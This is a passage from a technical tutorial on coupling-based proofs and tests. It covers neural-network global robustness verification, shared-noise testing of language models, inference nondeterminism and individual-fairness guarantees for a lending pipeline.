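Avanzini and colleagues also prove a result about *subsampling*, which many private training methods rely on. Suppose an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm runs on a random sample that includes each record of a database with probability γ. The combined procedure is then (ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)), γδ)-differentially private. If ε = 1 and each record has a 1% chance of inclusion, the new ε is about 0.017. The privacy improves for much the same reason as in gradient descent, since the record that differs is usually left out of the sample.

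### A proof exists, but someone still has to find it

A logic is *complete* for a class of claims if it can prove every true claim in the class. In 2024, Avanzini and colleagues proved completeness for several classes, including program equivalence, total variation distance and differential privacy. *Complete Quantum Relational Hoare Logics from Optimal Transport Duality* (Barthe, Gao and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to any output quantity with a fixed upper limit, again for programs that end with probability 1. The paper is mainly about quantum programs, but this result applies to ordinary ones.

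The proof uses Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, a theorem from *optimal transport*, the study of the cheapest way to move goods. We can think of a coupling as a plan for moving probability from run A's outputs to run B's, where c(x, y) is the cost of moving one unit from x to y. Suppose a haulier charges one fee per unit for collecting at x and another for delivering at y, and the two fees together never exceed c(x, y). Then the haulier can't earn more than the cheapest plan costs, and by the theorem, the best fees earn exactly that much.

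In the example with scores of 3 or 5 and 4 or 6, suppose the haulier pays x to collect a unit at x and charges y to deliver it at y. The net charge, y − x, is never more than the distance |x − y|. The haulier earns 5 − 4 = 1 on average under any coupling, so no coupling has an average distance below 1.

Each fee depends on only one run, so eRHL can handle the fees separately, as it did with events. To bound the average cost, it is enough to prove the same bound on the haulier's earnings for every allowed set of fees. This works for the difference in loss between two trained models because that difference can't exceed 1.

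Completeness doesn't provide a way to find the proof. Someone still has to choose the couplings and loop invariants, and show by other means that the program ends with probability 1. eRHL also lets a proof use any true inequality between expected values, so the hard part may be proving that inequality.

Treating the two runs separately can make this much harder. For gradient descent, it would require computing expected values over every possible sequence of 10,000 picks from 50,000 examples, and the number of sequences has 46,990 digits. The coupling proof avoids this because it only requires analyzing how one step changes the gap.

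## When the two runs enter a neural network with different inputs

The proof about the test harness didn't depend on the model's internals, because both runs sent the model the same prompt. If the prompts differ by even one word, we can't conclude anything from the black-box call rule.

A lender can delete the race field before calling a model, but not income. It may still want to promise that an extra $1,000 of income changes an applicant's chances only slightly. Proving that requires showing that the extra income changes the network's output only slightly.

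A trained network is a fixed function that turns an input into scores by multiplying, adding and applying simple nonlinear functions, without drawing any random numbers. Each run therefore puts all its probability on one list of scores. Two such distributions have only one coupling, so matching random choices doesn't help here. A forward pass (one calculation from input to output) is a long list of assignments, so in principle we could work backwards through it with the assignment rule. But this would produce a formula as large as the network, and we would still have to prove it.

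Couplings become useful again if the system makes a random choice after the network has finished. Suppose a lender's network computes a score z, and the lender approves with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The hard part is proving that the scores of two similar applicants differ by at most, say, 0.4. Given that bound, their approval probabilities differ by at most 0.1, and using the same random number for both decisions makes them agree at least 90% of the time.

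### Robustness around one input and across a region

Most research on verifying neural networks concerns *local robustness*. A network is locally robust at a particular input, such as a photo of a stop sign, if every input within a small distance r of it gets the same label.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a network as *globally robust* on a region if any two inputs in the region that differ by at most r in every coordinate have outputs that differ by at most s. In a pRHL judgment, the precondition Φ would be that both inputs are in the region and at most r apart, and the postcondition Ψ would be that the outputs are at most s apart.

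Local proofs about 1,000 past applicants don't cover the next applicant, while a global proof covers every applicant in the region. The global proof is harder because neither input is fixed.

Global robustness limits how much a score can change because requiring equal labels would be too strict. As in the earlier income example, a chain of small steps connects any two applicants, so only a network that gives everyone the same label would meet that requirement.

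### Following the difference through two copies

As with the product networks in the first section, the proof starts with two copies of the network. It then adds a variable for the difference between the copies at each neuron, and bounds these differences layer by layer:

1. At the input, each difference is between −r and r.
2. In a linear layer, each neuron adds up the previous layer's values with fixed weights, plus a constant. The constant is the same in both copies, so it cancels. The new difference is exactly the weighted sum of the old ones.
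3. Many networks then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the difference before ReLU is D, the difference after it is between 0 and D. If we know only that D is between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, we use two straight lines as limits:

l(u − D)/(u − l) ≤ difference after ReLU ≤ u(D − l)/(u − l)

These lines allow some combinations that can't occur, but they keep every condition linear. A standard solver can then find the largest output difference that the conditions allow. If that difference is at most s, the network is globally robust.

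RaVeN, a tool that Banerjee, Xu and Singh published in 2024, works this way. It also tracks each copy's own values. If a neuron's input is negative in both copies, for example, both outputs are zero and so is their difference.

### An example with two neurons

Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1, and this output:

z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

We want to know how far apart the outputs can be if each input differs by at most 0.1 between the runs. Let D₁ and D₂ be the input differences. Before ReLU, the differences at the two neurons are p = D₁ + D₂ and q = D₁ − D₂, both between −0.2 and 0.2. By the upper line in step 3, the differences after ReLU are at most (p + 0.2)/2 and (q + 0.2)/2. These bounds sum to D₁ + 0.2, and D₁ is at most 0.1, so the outputs differ by at most 0.3.

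If we bound each copy separately, each neuron's output is between 0 and 2, so z is between 0 and 4 and the two copies' outputs could be up to 4 apart. Even the exact range of z, which is 0 to 2, only shows that they are at most 2 apart.

| Method | Bound on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Separate copies, neuron by neuron | 4 |
| Separate copies, exact range of z | 2 |
| Paired copies | 0.3 |
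| True maximum | 0.2 |

The inputs (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0) reach the true maximum output difference, with outputs of 1.0 and 1.2. If we allowed the inputs to differ by at most 0.01, the paired bound would fall to 0.03, but the separate bounds would stay at 4 and 2 because they don't depend on how close the inputs are.

### False alarms and how to remove them

Suppose we want to prove that the outputs differ by at most 0.25. This is true, but the paired bound of 0.3 doesn't prove it. The solver might return the inputs (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) as a counterexample. The second neuron receives 0 in both runs, so its outputs must be equal, yet the straight lines allow them to differ by 0.1. When we run the network on both inputs, we get 1.2 and 1.0, which differ by only 0.2, so the counterexample is a false alarm.

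*Branch and bound* removes false alarms by splitting the problem into cases. We first split on the sign of q, the difference at the second neuron:

- If q ≤ 0, the second neuron can't increase the gap, and the first adds at most 0.2.
- If q ≥ 0, the bound is still 0.3, so we also split on the sign of p. If p ≤ 0, only the second neuron can increase the gap, by at most 0.2. If p ≥ 0, the gap is at most p + q = 2D₁, which is at most 0.2.

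The gap is at most 0.2 in every case, so the claim holds. Swapping the two runs covers the other direction.

Splitting on differences isn't always enough. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so inputs 0.1 apart give outputs 0.1 apart. But splitting only on the sign of the difference gives a bound of 0.2, no matter how many times we split. We have to split on the sign of x in each copy, which makes each ReLU linear.

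This splitting always gives an answer eventually, but it can take too long. Two copies of a network with 300 ReLUs have 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of signs. Solvers can rule out most of them early, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the problem is NP-complete even for a single input.

### How many problems SABRE solves

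Fukuda and colleagues built SABRE, a tool that first runs RaVeN. If RaVeN fails, SABRE splits on differences, choosing the neuron where it estimates a split will improve the bound most. They tested it on 817 problems about five networks. One, ACAS Xu, helps aircraft avoid collisions, and the other four recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), objects in small photos (CIFAR) or traffic signs (GTSRB).

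| Network | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting on individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |
| **Total** | | **817** | **115** | **204** | **102** |

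The last column gives the better result from two methods for each network. One splits the way RABBit, an earlier branch-and-bound tool, does. Fukuda and colleagues couldn't run RABBit itself because it checks a different property, whether a single disturbance can fool a network on many inputs. Splitting on differences chosen at random added 116 problems, so SABRE's choice of neuron matters a lot.

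RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems, or 39%. On average, RaVeN took about 3 seconds for ACAS Xu and about a minute for the convolutional MNIST network, while SABRE took about 86 seconds and 6.6 minutes. For CIFAR and GTSRB, SABRE used 47% and 39% of time limits that ranged from 30 minutes to two hours.

SABRE did worse than its rivals on CIFAR, mainly when the two inputs had to be very close together. For the closest pairs it added 5 problems, and both rivals added 16. For the pairs furthest apart, SABRE was ahead by 8 to 4. Fukuda and colleagues attribute SABRE's weaker results on CIFAR to the network's many ReLUs whose inputs can be either positive or negative.

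The proofs for the image networks are "global" only in a loose sense. In the MNIST and CIFAR problems, both images had to be within 2 to 12 brightness levels, out of 256, of a particular starting image. Such a proof lets both inputs vary, but it doesn't cover images outside that range.

### Training a network to make the proof easy

*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) avoids much of this difficulty by changing the network. It adds two simple models that set lower and upper limits on each of a deep network's internal outputs. Any value outside the limits is moved to the nearest limit, and a linear layer then computes the final score. The values stay within the limits whatever the deep network does, so a proof about the simple models and the linear layer is enough.

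During training, a solver searches for pairs of inputs that could break the property, and training penalises the violations it finds. Training continues until the solver proves that no such pair exists, which it did for every model in the experiments.

For one task, deciding whether a handwritten digit is a zero, the guarantee covers the whole input space. The models averaged 98.8% accuracy when r was 0.01 per pixel and 95.9% when r was 0.1, compared with 99.6% for an ordinary network.

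The guarantee also makes it easy to certify individual answers. If a score is more than s away from the boundary between "zero" and "not zero", changing each pixel by up to r can't change the answer. At r = 0.1, 90.6% of answers were both correct and certified. But about nine in ten digits aren't zeros, so a program that always outputs "not zero" would do almost as well, because its answer is the same for every input.

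CROWN-IBP, which trains networks to be robust only around the training images, reached 99.0% on the same measure. But it needs a separate calculation for each new image, and took 11.2 seconds for the test images, compared with 0.03 seconds for the SMiLE models. Francobaldi and colleagues also used SMiLE to limit how much a score changes when only a person's race changes.

### Networks made of logic gates

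Another option is to replace a network's arithmetic with logic. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) study networks in which each neuron is a gate, such as AND or XOR, that combines two bits. They encode two copies of the network in one logical formula that is true when two similar inputs get different labels. A SAT solver then either finds values that make the formula true, which give a counterexample, or proves that none exist. The formula describes the network exactly, so there are no false alarms.

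Their claim applies only when the network's confidence in its first answer is above a threshold, and they searched for the lowest threshold at which the claim holds. They used five datasets about people, with 7 to 16 features each, and networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates. Some queries took less than 10 seconds. But on the German Credit dataset, which has the most features, the search for a fairness threshold usually failed to finish within eight hours once layers had more than 100 gates.

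A proof of this kind can also establish a claim that covers no inputs. On an income dataset, Kresse and colleagues tested how well the networks tolerate changes in numerical features, which they had divided into up to 20 ranges. When a feature could move by four or five ranges, the threshold was so high that no input could reach it.

### The largest networks with proofs

Tools can handle much larger networks if only one input varies. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on an annual contest for these tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The largest network had 138 million parameters, and its problems ranged from changing one pixel of an image to changing all of them. But two of the contest's *transformers*, the type of network behind language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers had simplified them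 to make verification easier.

The contest also showed that the same network can compute different functions on different machines. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that disproved a claim on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently.

For very large networks, a Lipschitz bound is more practical than a solver. The outputs of an L-Lipschitz network are at most L times as far apart as its inputs, which gives global robustness for every r at once. Multiplying the bounds for the individual layers gives a valid L. In the two-neuron example, each layer can at most double the largest difference, so L = 4 and the outputs differ by at most 0.4, twice the true maximum. Such overestimates multiply across layers, so if each of 50 layers contributes a factor of 2, the final bound is about 10¹⁵ times too large.

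Brau and colleagues describe how to prevent this by building networks from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. *LipNeXt* (2026) applies this approach to image networks with a billion parameters, the largest with guarantees of this kind. These networks don't use *attention*, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens.

Attention is difficult because it multiplies values that both depend on the input. If the values are a and b in run A, and a′ and b′ in run B, the products differ by

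ab − a′b′ = (a − a′)b + a′(b − b′)

This depends on the values as well as their differences, so step 2 of the paired-copy method is no longer exact. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) identifies these products and softmax, which turns scores into weights, as the main obstacles. Standard attention also has no finite Lipschitz bound over all inputs.

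In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) therefore modified attention and trained transformers with 145 million parameters. A model with L below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. They matched the ordinary model's accuracy only with L = 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. The real sensitivity is probably far lower, since no internal value exceeded 160 in a sample of 393,000 tokens.

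*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) analyzed all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. When each token's internal values could change by 0.1% of their overall size, the bounds exceeded the largest change a search could find by about 1% of the head's range of movement. When the values could change by 1%, the excess was typically 10% to 14%. Certifying each head took about 22 seconds for prompts of about 20 tokens. Ataei certified the heads one at a time, so these results are not a proof about the whole model.

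### What this means for language models

None of these results gives a useful bound for a complete transformer of practical size. According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), existing guarantees for large language models apply to the software around the model, a distribution of prompts, a set of tests or a record of what the system did, but not to the transformer's worst case.

Better versions of today's bounds wouldn't be enough either. Most of them cover tiny numerical changes, but replacing a word in a prompt changes the model's internal values by a large amount. Small differences also add up over a long reply. Suppose we could prove that switching between two prompts changes each token's distribution by at most 0.01 in total variation distance, whatever the text so far. By the formula for repeated use, the bound for a 200-token reply would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.87.

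To get a coupling proof for a language model system, designers therefore have to build the system around this problem. They can give the model equal prompts in both runs, as the shuffling harness does, or limit the model's influence from outside, as Google's private text generator does by averaging over many prompts. If neither is possible, sampling is the main alternative. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification toolbox with a sampling mode for networks too large to analyze exactly, but the guarantees from this mode are only probabilistic.

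## Testing with shared randomness when no proof is possible

Someone who can't prove anything about a model can still run it on two prompts many times and compare the replies. Matching the random choices of the two runs, as a coupling proof does, removes many differences due only to chance. The rate at which matched runs disagree gives an upper bound on how far apart the two output distributions are.

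### Giving both runs the same noise

Most modern inference engines (the programs that run language models) pick each token with a method called *Gumbel-max*, according to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*. For each token i with probability pᵢ, the sampler draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and computes

scoreᵢ = ln pᵢ + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

The token with the highest score is selected. This is also the token with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ, which behaves like a random waiting time for an event that happens at rate pᵢ. Among several such events, each happens first with a probability equal to its share of the total rate. The probabilities pᵢ add up to 1, so token i is selected with probability pᵢ.

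The noise doesn't depend on the prompt, so two runs can share it even when their output probabilities differ. Each run on its own is still an ordinary sample from the model, so the pair is a coupling.

Suppose a lender's model answers "approve", "deny" or "refer" (to a human) with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in run A, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in run B. The total variation distance is 0.1. Here is one draw of the noise:

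| Token | Noise | Score in run A | Score in run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.20 | −0.51 + 0.20 = **−0.31** | −0.69 + 0.20 = −0.49 |
| deny | 0.50 | −1.20 + 0.50 = −0.70 | −1.20 + 0.50 = −0.70 |
| refer | 1.40 | −2.30 + 1.40 = −0.90 | −1.61 + 1.40 = **−0.21** |

Run A approves and run B refers. Most draws give the same answer in both runs. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, derive the exact probability of agreement for distributions p and q. It is the sum, over every token j that both runs can produce, of

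1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ)

The three tokens contribute 0.5, 0.273 and 0.1 to the probability of agreement, so the runs agree 87.3% of the time. Independent runs would agree 41% of the time, and runs under the best possible coupling would agree 90% of the time.

The best coupling does better than shared noise because it keeps every denial and only changes some approvals to referrals. With shared noise, 2.7% of draws change from "deny" to "refer", and another 2.7% change from "approve" to "deny".

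Daliri and colleagues also prove that if the total variation distance is d, runs with shared Gumbel noise agree with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d). The runs therefore disagree less than twice as often as under the best coupling, and when only two tokens are possible, the two rates are equal.

No other method can guarantee a higher rate of agreement if each run has to pick its token without knowing the other run's probabilities. Suppose three runs each choose evenly between two of three tokens, with a different token missing from each run. The distance between any two runs is 1/2. The three outputs can never all be equal, so at most one pair agrees at a time. Some pair therefore agrees at most a third of the time, which is (1 − 1/2)/(1 + 1/2).

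### Turning agreement into a bound

By the coupling inequality, an upper limit on how often coupled runs disagree is also an upper limit on the total variation distance.

Suppose a tester runs 3,000 coupled pairs and every pair agrees. If the true disagreement rate were 0.001, this would happen with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be even less likely. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the distance is at most about 0.001. With ten disagreements, the limit would be about 0.006. The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance, because restarting after every disagreement will eventually produce a series with none, which is no evidence that the rate is low.

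Independent runs can't give a bound like this when answers vary, because they often disagree even if their distributions are identical, as two fair coins do. Two independently generated stories would almost never match, so their disagreement rate would give a bound close to 1, which is too loose to be useful.

Comparing how often each answer appears works better, but it takes many runs. If about half of a model's answers are yes, 3,000 independent runs on each prompt can measure the difference between the two rates only to within about 0.025. The method doesn't work for stories, because hardly any story appears twice. A tester who can read the model's probabilities for a one-token answer can calculate the distance directly from them, without sampling.

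The two runs in a pair share their noise, but each new pair needs fresh noise, because the calculation for 3,000 pairs assumes that the pairs are independent. They aren't if they share a seed (the number that determines all the random draws). *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B answered 500 multiple-choice questions with the same seed, noise that favoured "B" on one question favoured it on many others. From one pass through the questions to the next, the shares of A, B, C and D answers varied about 12 times as much as they would have by chance. The number of correct answers looked normal, so checking only accuracy would have missed the problem.

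The bound's scope depends on how the tester chose the prompts. If all 3,000 pairs of runs used the same two prompts, the bound applies to those two prompts. If the tester drew a new pair of prompts each time, it applies to the average distance over the distribution they came from. No number of runs extends the result to every pair that the input relation allows. Certificates of bias in language models have the same limit.

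Bounding the distance separately for many pairs of prompts takes many runs. To bound it by 0.001 for each of 100 pairs, with 95% confidence that all 100 bounds hold, a tester needs about 7,600 runs per pair with no disagreements.

### Why frequent disagreement proves little

A high disagreement rate may mean only that the coupling is poor. This can happen even with shared noise, because the guarantee from Daliri and colleagues covers one token at a time.

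Suppose a reply has 200 tokens, and at each step the model chooses between two words. It picks the first with probability 0.50 in run A and 0.51 in run B, regardless of the preceding text. With shared noise, the runs differ at 1% of steps, so 87% of the pairs of replies differ somewhere. Yet the distance between the two distributions of replies is only about 0.11. The runs can be told apart only by how often the first word appears. That count averages 100 in run A and 102 in run B, and it typically varies by about 7 from one reply to the next.

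For one-token answers, the guarantee implies that if runs with shared Gumbel noise disagree with probability r, the distance is at least r/(2 − r). In the lending example, r is 0.127, so the distance is at least 0.068. For longer replies, the tester needs an event that is more likely in one run than in the other, such as a reader model attributing the story to a particular secret word.

Even a real difference may not have the cause the tester suspects. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, the model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. They also reanalysed a study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. After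 they allowed for the effect of paraphrasing, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The same method did find clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

As a control, the tester can give both runs the same prompt and the same noise. The runs should then always agree, so any disagreement must come from the hardware or software that runs the model.

### Comparing two models

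Shared noise can also reduce the number of runs needed to compare two models on the same prompts. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tester who doesn't know that two models are identical copies. If the tester samples from them independently, the copies often give different answers, and it takes many runs to establish that they are equally accurate. They give the same answer every time when they share noise.

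Sharing noise reduces the number of samples needed by lowering the variance of the difference in scores. Suppose one model answers a two-choice question correctly with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5. The average difference in their scores is 0.1 however we pair the runs. But the variance of the difference is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49 with independent runs, and only 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09 with shared noise. The number of samples needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so shared noise requires 82% fewer samples.

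Savings on real benchmarks were smaller. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested six Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, three of them compressed versions of the largest, on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, running every question with ten seeds. With shared noise, they needed 40% fewer samples to compare the 1-billion and 3-billion models on college computer science to the same accuracy. The saving reached 75% for the most similar models and disappeared for very different ones, whose scores were uncorrelated even with the same noise. Tests with Mistral and Qwen models, and on mathematics and programming problems, gave similar results. The models must share a vocabulary, so that each token's noise has a counterpart in the other model.

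Many leaderboards instead show a judge two replies and count how often each model wins. Here shared noise can change the result itself, even with unlimited samples. In an example from the paper, three models answer two prompts, each with one right and one wrong answer, and a model wins when it is right and its opponent is wrong:

| Model | Right on prompt 1 | Right on prompt 2 | Average accuracy | Win rate, independent | Win rate, shared noise |
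|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 |

Model 3 ranks first and model 1 last with independent sampling, but model 1 ranks first with shared noise, in line with its accuracy. Independent runs produce many lucky wins on prompt 1, since any of the models can be right while another happens to be wrong.

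In this example, counting a tie as half a win would remove the conflict, because a model's wins minus its losses then depend only on the accuracies. That doesn't work when replies can have more than two levels of quality. In the earlier example of scores, one model's replies score 3 or 5 and the other's score 4 or 6. If we pair 3 with 4 and 5 with 6, the second model always wins. If we pair 3 with 6 and 5 with 4, each model wins half the time.

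Corvelo Benz and colleagues found a milder version of this effect with real models. They gave the six Llama models 500 questions from users of a chatbot comparison site and had GPT-4o judge the replies. With independent sampling, the 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit compressed version tied for first place, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared noise, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the uncompressed model was clearly ahead.

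They suggest that a model's apparent advantage under independent sampling may come from randomness in how it generates text. The two methods may instead measure different things. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a later paper on coupled evaluation, points out that the quantity a pairwise judge measures can depend on the coupling. A difference in average scores depends only on the two output distributions, while a win rate also depends on how we pair the outputs. People who compare two chatbots see independent runs, so the independent win rate describes what they would experience. Anyone who publishes a win rate should say whether the sampling was independent or coupled.

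### Sharing noise in practice

With an open model, a tester can share noise simply by sending both prompts with the same seed. Ali notes that the vLLM engine gives each seeded request its own random number generator and samples in a way equivalent to Gumbel-max. Another option, described in *Gumbel Machine* (2026), is to record the noise from one run and replay it after changing the prompt.

Companies that sell access to closed models often don't offer reliable control over randomness. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, but its guide, *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, described the outputs as only "mostly deterministic". In a later forum thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that the newer Responses interface has no seed setting and that the older interface marks it as deprecated. Microsoft's *reproducible output* page says that replies can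 vary even when the seed and the reported system configuration are the same.

An unreliable seed can make the runs disagree more often, which loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it, because the coupling inequality holds however poorly the runs are matched. A change to either run's own distribution is more serious. For example, if a provider stored replies and returned the same one for similar prompts, the runs would agree perfectly and we would learn nothing about the model. Turning the randomness off has a similar drawback, since the result then applies to a version of the system that users may never see.

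Even with good seeds, the runs diverge after the first token that differs, because the model is then continuing two different texts. If one run also uses an extra word, the noise used for the final answer in one run is used for a different word in the other. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes the same problem in simulations where two scenarios reuse one seed, and proposes tying each random draw to an event instead of its position in the sequence. A tester could do something similar by reserving separate noise for the final answer. Comparing only the final answers instead of the full replies also helps.

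The last obstacle is that the same model can compute slightly different probabilities for the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. Horace He, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traces most of the variation to *batching*, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The number of requests affects the order of the additions. He asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

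Differences this small still matter for long replies. When Karvonen and colleagues recomputed each token on a different set-up with the same seed and preceding text, over 98% of tokens matched. If exactly 98% matched at every step, only about 2% of 200-token replies would match completely. A tester who wants a bound near 0.001 therefore needs much tighter control over the computation.

Horace He rewrote the routines that do the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affects the order of additions. All 1,000 replies were then identical, but a test workload on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. vLLM's *batch invariance* mode and the mode described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) use this approach. Both accept a seed for each request, so they also work with random sampling.

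The slowdown can be larger on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request requiring repeatable output cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) avoids some of this slowdown by keeping the ordinary fast routines and controlling the size of the batches they receive. It was 15% to 324% faster than batch-invariant inference across three large models.

Besides batching, the number of GPUs a model is split across can also change its outputs, as the 2026 conference paper *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reduce rounding differences by storing the model's weights in 16 bits but doing all the arithmetic in 32. For a coupled test, the simplest precaution is to run both prompts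 on the same hardware with the same settings.

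## Fairness: similar people, similar decisions

Testing can show that a lender rarely treats two similar applicants differently, but guaranteeing similar treatment for every such pair requires a proof. Adding a random step to the lender's decisions can make that proof possible.

Dwork and colleagues gave the standard definition of *individual fairness*. Someone first chooses a distance d(x, y) between any two people, which is small if they are alike in the ways that matter for the decision. Let M(x) be the distribution of decisions that person x can receive. The decision rule is fair if, for every pair of people,

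D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. If D is the total variation distance, two applicants at distance 0.1 can have chances of approval that differ by at most 0.1. Equivalently, some coupling makes their decisions disagree with probability at most 0.1.

D can also be the smallest t for which each decision's two probabilities are within a factor e^t of each other. With this D, the definition becomes ε-differential privacy if we replace people with databases and set the distance between two databases to ε times the number of records that are in only one of them. Proof methods therefore carry over, and *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) points out that couplings are central to both fields.

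### Who decides which people are similar

A lender that could choose d freely could put every two applicants at distance 1, and any decision rule would then pass because the total variation distance is never more than 1. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the distance or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They also say that justifying the availability of such a measure is one of the most challenging parts of their approach.

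If lenders define the distance between two people as the difference in their credit scores, a rough measure they already have, the definition allows any unfairness that the scores contain. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) considers asking a panel of experts to rate the similarity of a small sample of pairs instead. No method based on such a sample can guarantee fairness for every pair, so the paper aims for a weaker guarantee.

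A coupling proof can't settle this dispute because it takes the distance as given, but it does make the disagreement more specific. A critic can accept the proof and still argue that a $2,000 difference in income should count for less.

### When only the protected attribute changes

In an important special case, two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race, are at distance zero. Their decisions must then have the same distribution. A lender can guarantee this by deleting the race field before anything else reads the application.

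This protection is weak because other fields can act as proxies. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of zip codes, which can be highly correlated with ethnicity. Dwork and colleagues argue that months of browsing history can reveal a person's group even after someone deletes every explicit mention of it. A regulator could also set the distance to zero for applicants who differ only in zip code, but it would have to find each proxy first.

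Deleting the attribute can even cause unfairness. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, one group steers its most talented students towards engineering, while everyone else steers theirs towards finance. An employer who ignores group membership and hires finance graduates will miss the most talented people in the first group. To treat equally talented people alike, the employer has to know which group they belong to.

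Another approach compares each person with who they would have been if the protected attribute were different. This hypothetical person might have a different address, school or income, so the comparison depends on a theory of what the attribute affects.

### A proof for a lending pipeline

Suppose a lender wants its guarantee to cover small differences in income as well as any difference in race. It uses this program:

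```
1  x        ←  prepare(application)
2  score    ←  Network(x)
3  noisy    ←$ score + Laplace noise of scale 1
4  decision ←  "approve" if noisy ≥ cutoff, otherwise "deny"
```

The input relation Φ is that the two applications agree in every field except race and income, and that the incomes differ by at most $2,000. We want to prove

pipeline ~⟨0.2, 0⟩ pipeline : Φ ⟹ decision⟨1⟩ = decision⟨2⟩

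**Preparation.** Line 1 deletes the race field, caps income at $200,000 and divides it by 200,000. Capping never widens the gap between two incomes, so the two prepared incomes differ by at most 0.01, and all other fields are equal. This step could fail if the program sorted incomes into bands instead, because applicants earning $49,999 and $50,001 might land in different bands and the network would receive quite different inputs.

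Suppose a verification tool has proved that, for any two possible applicants, the network's scores differ by at most 0.2 whenever the prepared incomes differ by at most 0.01 and the other inputs are equal.

The scores differ by at most 0.2 before noise is added, and the noise has scale 1. By the Laplace rule, the noisy scores can therefore be made equal with ε = 0.2, which gives a factor e^ε of about 1.22.

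**Cut-off.** Equal noisy scores lead to equal decisions, so line 4 costs nothing.

If one applicant has a 0.50 chance of approval, the other's chance is at least 0.50/1.22, or 0.409. The same bound applies to denials, so the other applicant's chance of denial is also at least 0.409, and their chance of approval is at most 0.591. Both limits can be reached. If the first applicant's score is exactly at the cut-off, the other has a 0.409 chance of approval with a score 0.2 lower, and a 0.591 chance with a score 0.2 higher.

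If one applicant has a 1% chance of approval, the other's chance is between 0.82% and 1.22%. A bound of 0.1 on total variation distance would allow anything up to 11%.

The guarantee also extends to larger differences in income. Ten steps of $2,000 give ε = 2, so the chances of approval for two applicants whose incomes differ by $20,000 can differ by a factor of up to 7.4.

### Without the noise

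If we remove line 3, the network stays just as smooth, but one applicant can score 0.1 above the cut-off and the other 0.1 below it. The lender then always approves the first and denies the second, so no finite ε satisfies the bound for this pair. With the noise, their chances of approval are 0.548 and 0.452.

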